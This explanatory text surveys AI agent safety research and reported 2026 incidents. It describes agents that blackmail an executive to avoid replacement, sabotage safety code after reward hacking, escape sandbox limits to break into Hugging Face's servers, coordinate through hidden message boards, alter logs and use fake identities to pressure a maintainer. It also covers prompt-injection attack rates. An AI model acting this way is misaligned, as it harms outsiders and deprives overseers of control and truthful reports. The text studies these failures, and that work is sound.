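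Part of that difference comes from whose work is timed. METR's testers are new to each project, while a company's researchers know their own code, and Naam cites an estimate that this could make the researchers' times up to ten times shorter. Even a tenfold reduction would leave a gap of three to four times. Real work also has vaguer goals and depends more on other people. Witkin notes that METR acknowledges that few of its tasks penalize mistakes, whereas an agent at work can do damage it can't undo. Naam's figures are rough, but they are a good reason not to treat a tested horizon as the length of job a company can safely delegate.

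Neither kind of measurement separates the model's contribution from the scaffold's. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model and adjusts it before the main test. It left GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 out of its January revision partly because they would have needed significant changes to the scaffold that runs tool calls. Part of the long-term rise in task length may therefore reflect both better scaffolds and models that can use them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to models' greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Marcus thinks code interpreters, checking programs and scaffolds explain much of the recent gain.

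METR's comparison of two testing systems settles only a small part of this dispute. On the same original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with one system and 270 with the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 and 164. These differences are small next to the growth since 2023. But both systems gave the model tools and let it respond to the results, so the comparison can't show how much of the horizon depends on having tools. Subtracting the shorter horizons of models without a reasoning trace wouldn't show how much the scaffold contributes either, because those horizons come from different tasks.

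Usage data have the same problem, since Anthropic kept changing Claude Code while it released new models. A randomised trial could at least measure what the whole agent adds to people's work. METR has run such trials with software developers, but by early 2026 it considered the method unreliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

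## Experiments on whether safe conversation leads to safe action

A time horizon measures how large a job an agent can finish, but not whether it will refuse jobs it should refuse or do damage while working. Developers taught early chat models to turn down harmful requests mainly by rewarding safe replies. This training might carry over to tool calls, since they are also text. But a model could learn to write a refusal without learning to withhold the tool call.

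An agent can do harm for three reasons. The user of the coding agent that repairs the averaging program, for example, might ask it to copy customers' data to a private account. Or the user might be honest, but a file in the project might contain harmful instructions that a stranger wrote for the agent. Or nobody might intend any harm, but the agent might change a system it has no permission to touch so that the test passes.

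### Harmful requests in chat and with tools

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) collected 100 harmful tasks for an agent that controls a web browser and paired each with a chat version (*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*). In one pair, the chat user asks for an email that would persuade someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser agent has to write the email to a particular address. GPT-4o attempted 12 per cent of the tasks in chat and 74 per cent as a browser agent. Other models were more consistent, and agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11 and 10 per cent respectively.

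To find the cause, the researchers gave the chat models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, but the models still refused about as often. They also put a web page of about 25,000 tokens in front of each chat request, which made a difference only for Gemini 1.5. So neither tools nor long inputs were enough to explain GPT-4o's change. Kumar and colleagues suggest that safety training had not covered agents, which combine tools and long inputs, but they did not vary the training to test this.

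Their figures count attempts, not successes. GPT-4o did most of the scoring and made some errors in both directions. For safety, 77 of the tasks ran on simplified imitations of websites.

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, found a smaller gap. They wrote 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, and gave agents imitation tools that returned prepared results. For some tasks, they also wrote similar requests that a model could answer in chat.

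| Model | Refused as an agent (%) | Refused in chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8 | 88.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6 | 95.5 |

The paper reports 76 tasks in the chat set, but every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 44. If the real sample is 44, the gap is only three tasks for each Claude model and ten for GPT-4o. The agents' standard instructions were also to use all necessary tools and not to ask the user questions, which may have encouraged them to go ahead.

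Refusal rates also depend heavily on the tasks. In *SafeArena* (2025), a test of web agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6 per cent of harmful requests, a far lower rate than in AgentHarm.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with imitation tools for six fields such as finance and law. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The study counted runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call but also refused in its final reply. When the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 runs, about 5 per cent of the harmful ones. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply in 266 runs, but it had made a forbidden call in 211 of them.

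These results don't always mean that a model's words contradicted its actions. The researchers scored the reply that came after the last tool call, so a model could look up a record, see that it was private, and then refuse to pass it on. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that retrieved data counted as forbidden. A model that only looked up the record would still have accessed something it shouldn't have, but that is a different failure from refusing a request and carrying it out anyway.

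The study also shows that a model can seem safe because it does little. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80 per cent of harmful runs, compared with 21 to 33 per cent for the other models, but it made no tool call in 74 per cent of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24 per cent. When the scaffold blocked forbidden calls, the models attempted them about as often as before, but less private data appeared in their replies.

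In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the gap more directly. They tested five open models on 384 harmful requests, each in a chat version and in versions with tools. For the requests a model refused in chat, they counted how often it made an unsafe tool call when given tools.

| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe tool call after a chat refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
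| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 13.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 |

Command R's low figure is again due to how rarely it used tools. It made calls for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the instructions helped some models much more than others, cutting Gemma's rate from 25 to 3 per cent but Qwen's only from 63 to 39 per cent.

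The versions with tools also named particular tools, while the chat versions did not mention any. The gap therefore reflects both having tools and the different wording. This may be one reason Gupta and colleagues found a large gap while Kumar and colleagues saw little change from adding tools, though the two studies also used different models.

Gupta and colleagues also examined the models' hidden states, where earlier research had found a direction associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were present. Its strength also helped to predict what a model would do. In a random pair of one safe and one unsafe run, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Restoring the signal to its chat level stopped between 13 and 90 per cent of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then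 made no call at all. Since some unsafe calls remained, the weaker signal is only part of the cause. Strengthening the signal further stopped nearly all of them, but it also stopped harmless tool use or spoiled the output.

The main results of these studies don't separate runs in which the model detected that it was being tested from runs in which it didn't. Simulated tools and invented records may have made the tests easy to detect, and a model that detects that its actions have no real consequences could behave better or worse than it would in real use.

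Companies now directly test how agents respond to harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 88.34 per cent of malicious computer-use tasks without extra safeguards, according to figures from Anthropic's system card republished by the security company NeuralTrust. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests to its coding agent much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that score the model's actions as well as its final reply, and reports that Astra was better at avoiding harmful actions. These results suggest that training on agentic tasks helps. But a refusal rate for agents can't show whether the gap between chat and agentic tasks has closed unless the model is also given the same requests in chat.

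### Hostile text in what the agent reads

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the developer and the user priority over text from elsewhere. But the same network processes all the tokens, so this priority is a learned tendency that can fail. If a web page contains a sentence in the form of a command, the model has to work out that it should read the sentence without obeying it. The box game described earlier involved a related confusion, in which a model treated its own choice as an expert's.

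Text that exploits this weakness is called a prompt injection. OpenAI distinguishes between direct attacks, where users try to override the developer's instructions, and indirect attacks, where third-party material redirects the agent. In an indirect attack, the user may have asked for something harmless and may never see the hostile text.

If a chat model without tools makes this mistake, the user gets a bad answer and can ignore it, but an agent's scaffold may send an email or delete a file before anyone has read the output. The agent's permissions limit the damage it can do, so an agent that can only read public web pages is much less dangerous than one that can also open its user's mailbox.

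The security company Gray Swan measures how often such attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers two later models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate (%) |
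|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 1 | 4.7 |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 10 | 33.6 |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 100 | 63 |
| Opus 4.6, writing code | 200 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 1 | 17.8 |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 200 | 78.6 |
| Opus 4.6, the same with safeguards | 200 | 57.1 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0 |

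The success rate for a single attempt understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 38 per cent of the time, and in 100 attempts about 99 per cent of the time. The measured rates are lower, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, but 63 per cent after 100 attempts is still far too high for an agent with access to a company's accounts. The setting matters just as much, since Opus 4.6 resisted every attack when it wrote code and failed most often when it controlled a screen.

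The newest results are much better. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. On OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, robustness rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent with Astra. At that rate, an agent would still follow about 21 of 10,000 similar attacks. OpenAI used the same automated approach to generate attacks for training and for its internal tests, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more often.

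A fixed set of scenarios can't fully reproduce real attackers, who choose their targets and change their methods. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. For now, limiting what an agent can access remains useful even when its model rarely makes this mistake.

### Harmful means that nobody requested

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in simulated businesses. In the best-known scenario, the model managed a company's email and had an ordinary business goal. It then read that the company was about to replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, though no person or hostile text had told it to.

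Anthropic reported that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do harm of this kind, but said it knew of no such case in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses Anthropic's summary of these findings as survey material.

Anthropic acknowledges that it closed off milder options, so the model had to choose between failing at its goal and causing harm. It also placed the threat and the compromising secret close together in a short set of emails. In a story, a detail like the affair would normally turn out to matter, and a network trained on human writing may have continued the story. The 96 per cent figure therefore applies to one carefully built situation and does not estimate how often agents blackmail people in general. The experiment also had no matched chat version, so it shows harmful action but does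 not measure a gap between conversation and action.

Claude Opus 4 doesn't seem to have blackmailed the executive because it recognised the test. When Anthropic had the model consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is. But the comparison groups runs by the model's own conclusion, so whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

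Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* bears more directly on safety training. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real training tasks they knew could be cheated in those ways. The model learned to cheat, as expected from the earlier account of reward hacking, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for the researchers' own safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs.

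The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. It behaved well on chat-style tests but continued to misbehave on agentic tasks. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the comparisons of finished models, because the researchers controlled the training and could see what changed. It also supports Kumar and colleagues' suggestion about gaps in the training data, especially since more varied safety training reduced the problem. The model may simply have learned to behave safely on inputs that resembled its safety training, which would not require it to recognise the chat tests as tests.

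The researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose vulnerable tasks, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in normal development. They also found that when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra, a much more capable agent, in simulated environments. According to Forkast, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on. It wrote malicious code, created fake identities and pushed malware into software repositories. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's system card describes independent evaluations involving such attacks, but that the launch announcement omits them.

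OpenAI's own test was more reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. Socket argues that the outside findings undercut the idea that Astra behaves much better. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both sets of results can be correct, because a model can respect a clearly stated boundary in one setting and overlook it in another. Attacks in a simulation don't show how often the released product would attack, especially since OpenAI monitors the product's tool use for misaligned behaviour. But they are a good reason not to assume that OpenAI's 0 per cent result holds in other settings.

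Astra could sometimes tell that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, found signs of this in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort, Forkast reports. That figure comes from Apollo's tests, so it can't be applied to AISI's runs. OpenAI warned in the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace, so a trace that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

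## Reports of incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations without being asked to. The best-documented cases happened during tests of hacking ability, for which developers and evaluators had switched off some safeguards. Ordinary users have also reported many smaller incidents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report on the attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which drew on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages to one another.

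The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to obtain a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The agents were told to use only that weakness and warned that any other method would fail. Each agent worked on an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, but it could install software from a package server inside OpenAI that did have internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

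The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, and accidentally left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages.

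OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents. By the next day, some had found a new way to leave messages on the server. About 1,200 agents eventually used the new message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, then exploited flaws in the company's software to gain more access. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its data-processing servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its network and downloaded four private code repositories.

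Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert warned OpenAI of suspicious activity in its own network, where agents had also gained administrator access. The next day, a week after the attack had ended, investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and discovered OpenAI's role in the break-in. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model.

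A model that only answered questions might have explained how to break into a server, but a person would have had to carry out the instructions. The agents needed only a tool for installing software to get onto the internet.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think that most of the attack was instead an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would help them fool this check.

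OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. The agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks without attacking anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account, acknowledges that many agents kept working on the attack days after they had found the correct flag. The disagreement about motive matters for prevention because keeping answers off the internet would stop an agent that was looking for them, but not one looking for information about the scorer.

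Impossible tasks clearly contributed to agents' use of the message board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there. A task in this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. Agents were also more likely to use the message board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

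The reasoning traces that Wijk and colleagues read show that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they expected the results to help the group. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board, with a deadline of six minutes. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July, before Wijk and colleagues read the traces, that the agents might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

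No user or developer had given these orders, but agents often acted on them. This resembles a prompt injection, except that no outside attacker wrote the text. OpenAI had trained the internal model to collaborate with other agents, which may have made it more likely to follow their requests.

The two reports also differ on whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined, in which an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use a different record. All the alterations the outside researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.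 But the researchers couldn't rule out that they had missed more careful alterations.

Their reading of the transcripts has another weakness. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. Wijk and colleagues caught several of Sol's errors, expect that others remain, and say they can't rule out that it misled them.

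### What caused the attack

OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot. OpenAI also uses the words "warning shot" in its shorter account.

The claim that the combination was rare is harder to accept. Agents had created a message board in May. After OpenAI erased it, they created two more on 8 July, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. However, these events were not independent, because OpenAI had trained the internal model while the May board existed, and the model may have learned in training that such boards were useful.

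OpenAI's investigation suggests that reinforcement learning was a cause. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI then reviewed reasoning traces from one of the internal model's training runs and found that agents probed their surroundings in unauthorised ways more often as the run went on. This is the kind of reward hacking described earlier, on a larger scale.

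Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this explanation. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate the training, and they could not run the internal model themselves. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to find out whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

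An account of one attack also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the attack would have happened with solvable tasks, a less persistent model or no message board. In a later experiment, OpenAI replaced its simple research set-up with the scaffold and instructions that its customers use in Codex, and the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. The result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells Codex. It suggests that the scaffold and instructions matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that the training was harmless.

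### An agent that pressured a real programmer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident less than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents full internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

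The most serious case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent people files and messages to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

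One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. Agents in tests by two organisations had therefore found unplanned ways to work together.

AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the activity had started on 25 July. AISI found no evidence that it had harmed anyone.

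Unlike most incident reports, this one gives the number of runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Mistakes in some of the prompts also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. In other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went beyond its task, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that a model with safety training needed such an instruction.

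AISI's evidence is mixed on whether the agent understood that the people were real. It may have treated them as part of a simulation. The simulated safety tests described earlier raised the opposite problem, because a model that recognised the test might have behaved better than it would in real use. A model that only answered questions could have written the same persuasive messages, but a person would have had to create the fake accounts and send the messages.

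Anthropic also reported that a model went beyond its intended limits and acted against real systems without authorisation. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, compared this case with those at OpenAI and AISI. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* finds a "concerning convergence of behaviors", including deception and acquiring resources without permission.

### Incidents in ordinary use

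The agents at OpenAI and AISI were tested with fewer safeguards than commercial products have. To find incidents in ordinary use, researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched the social network X for screenshots and links that showed what AI systems had written or done. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

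The researchers started with about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI together with signs of trouble or surprise. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for evidence of "scheming", which the researchers define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They counted the 895 posts that scored at least 5 as credible, and combining reports of the same event reduced these to 698 incidents.

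| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, the lowest score that qualified. A 5 means that scheming or something related is more plausible than a mundane explanation, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about the report's credibility. The count also includes behaviour that was misaligned but not covert, or covert but not misaligned. In an opinion piece for Sify, Bordoloi complains that the study's case rests on its language when it should rest on its data. The criticism is fair when applied to headlines about 698 cases of scheming, though the researchers do call the incidents "scheming-related".

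The scoring may also have let in many false reports. The researchers tested it on 52 posts that two people had also scored, and Opus agreed with the people slightly better than they agreed with each other. But Opus scored 183,420 posts in all. If it wrongly gave 0.3 per cent of them a score of 5 or more, that would produce about 550 false reports, over half of the 895. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect such an error rate.

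The researchers' main finding was that the number of incidents they counted rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. To check whether people were simply talking more about the subject, they also counted all posts that passed the first filter, which rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general, which rose 1.3-fold. More discussion therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. But neither comparison accounts for how many agents people were using. If people used about five times as many agents by March, incidents could have risen this much without any agent becoming less reliable.

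In the highest-scoring incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The maintainer described the incident publicly, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which included no request for anything like the post.

The Centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). July's count was close to the 319 in the last month of the original study. Unless the method changed, the count must have fallen during the spring before it rose again. In July, OpenAI also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face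 attack, and this disclosure may have encouraged people to post about their own agents.

Most of the recorded incidents did no great harm, but the Observatory found that the share in its more serious categories had risen, especially for deception and for acting against users' intentions. Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports these findings and describes a case in Australia in which a personal agent, without its user's knowledge, removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to make room for the user. The agent later apologised but couldn't put the stranger back on the list.

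### Access, boundaries and monitoring

In every case reported in enough detail to judge, an agent had a goal and enough access to affect people uninvolved in its task. The limits on that access were weak in different ways. OpenAI's agents shared a server with a route to the internet, AISI had set no fine-grained limits on where its agents could connect, and the gym agent could change a list that affected other people.

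Monitoring was weak too. AISI had none designed to watch its agents as they worked. The Hugging Face case shows that an alert isn't enough, because OpenAI's systems detected the message board two weeks before the attack and people decided to let the run continue. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that since the summer, developers have improved containment faster than their ability to detect a loss of control.

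Without tools, a model could not have broken into a server, published a blog post or changed a waiting list. But some of the incidents the Centre counted took place in ordinary chatbot conversations, where a model can mislead its user without tools.

Nobody knows how many incidents have gone unnoticed. The Observatory sees only what people post on X, and most of its reports come from software developers, who are more likely than other users to recognise that something has gone wrong. Companies have the full records of their own tests, but they may not examine them closely. OpenAI, for example, worked out much of what its agents had done in May only after the July attack.

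METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. This is mildly reassuring, but a case in which an agent succeeded at this would probably never have reached the list.

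## Arguments for building predictors that do not act

The agents in these incidents could carry out their own decisions, so bad decisions took effect before anyone reviewed them. Some researchers therefore want the most capable AI systems only to predict, leaving action to people or simple programs that people can inspect.

### Tool AI and its critics

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out an early version of this idea in 2012. He compared a "tool" with an "agent", two programs that both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then displays the action and the reasons for it, while the agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. Nothing in its design would lead it to trick a driver who prefers another route. Karnofsky thought that a tool with general intelligence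 would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent, and that people should expect general AI to take this form by default.

The essayist Gwern quotes this proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and gives two main arguments against it. The first is economic. People usually want a result rather than advice on how to get it, and having a person approve each step slows the work. If an agent needs ten minutes for a job and a person needs another ten to approve it, making the agent infinitely fast would only halve the total time. The person's contribution may also lose its value. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, the people at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, including mouse slips.

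Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better because they can choose their own data. Suppose a part breaks above some load between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, and a system has to find that load to within a kilogram. If the loads are random, it would need on the order of 1,000 tests. If it picks each load itself, it can halve the remaining range with each test and finish in ten. Choosing its own data also helps with the earlier problem that records of experts contain few mistakes to learn from. And an agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so in principle it never has to do worse than a tool.

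However, Gwern uses "action" very broadly. Much of the evidence in the essay concerns choices inside a network, such as which parts of an input to process further. A language model that only predicts text makes such choices too, so this evidence doesn't show that a predictor would benefit from acting on the outside world.

In *Tools want to become agents*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that if a tool has to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its owner's resources, the best plan for almost any goal could be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal." This is because the tool is itself one of those resources, and it may be more capable than anything else the owner has. The plan need not be explicit, and might only require people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

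One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carried on. A reply pointed out that the instruction to "suggest a plan and stop" does not limit what the plan contains. Another commenter asked how anyone could keep people from making a tool more like an agent, when each small change would seem like a good idea at the time.

That last question comes closest to what happened. Researchers wrote the scaffolds for WebGPT and ReAct, and companies built products on the same pattern, so no language model had to propose becoming an agent. Armstrong's argument is about a far more capable planner, so it remains untested.

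Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. Companies now sell agents widely, and some users of Claude Code approve all its actions automatically. His prediction about learning was partly right. Training models on their own attempts brought large gains, but their broad knowledge came from predicting a fixed body of text, which is how a tool would learn. Karnofsky was right that choosing an action and carrying it out would remain separate steps, since a scaffold executes the model's requests. But this separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, because a developer only has to replace the program that displays a suggestion with one that executes it.

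### The Scientist AI design

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has revived the case for systems that don't act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. They foresee it helping human scientists, checking agents' actions, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and others, 2026) describes the Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, in more detail. The paper sets out requirements and proofs but does not report a working system.

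The first step is to rewrite the training text so that it records who claimed what. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The rewritten text records that the company said this on a particular date, but not whether it is true. Even "Hello!" becomes a record that a named person said it. Only direct measurements, outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements count as facts. The 2026 design specifies what this rewriting must achieve but includes no algorithm for it.

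A second trained model, called the Explainer, then proposes explanations for each record. For a claim, one explanation must be that it is true. Others might be that the company wants to sell the product or has made a mistake.

The Predictor estimates how probable each explanation is. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ( · ) = P₀( · | Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the fixed dataset of n records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any data. The intended prior is broad, for example one that favours explanations with shorter descriptions. Suppose the prior probability that the product is safe is 0.5, and the company would call it safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. After the company's statement, the probability that the product is safe is

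0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

Suppose an independent laboratory then reports a fault, which it would do for 5 per cent of safe products and 50 per cent of unsafe ones. The probability that the product is safe falls to about 0.14. An ordinary language model asked to continue the company's advertisement would probably still write that the product was safe.

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a realistic dataset, so a neural network approximates it. The posterior is the single best solution to the training objective, and according to the paper, the network should get closer to it with more computation.

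Developers must train the Predictor using only the fixed data and the prior. They must not reward a prediction for what happened after someone used it, or choose between versions of the Predictor by how they performed after release. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of its own answers. If people later observe those effects, they can include the observations in a larger dataset for a new training run.

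Finally, a scaffold decides whether to release each answer. Its designers name a harmful event H, and the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. Call these probabilities p₁ and p₀. The scaffold withholds the answer if

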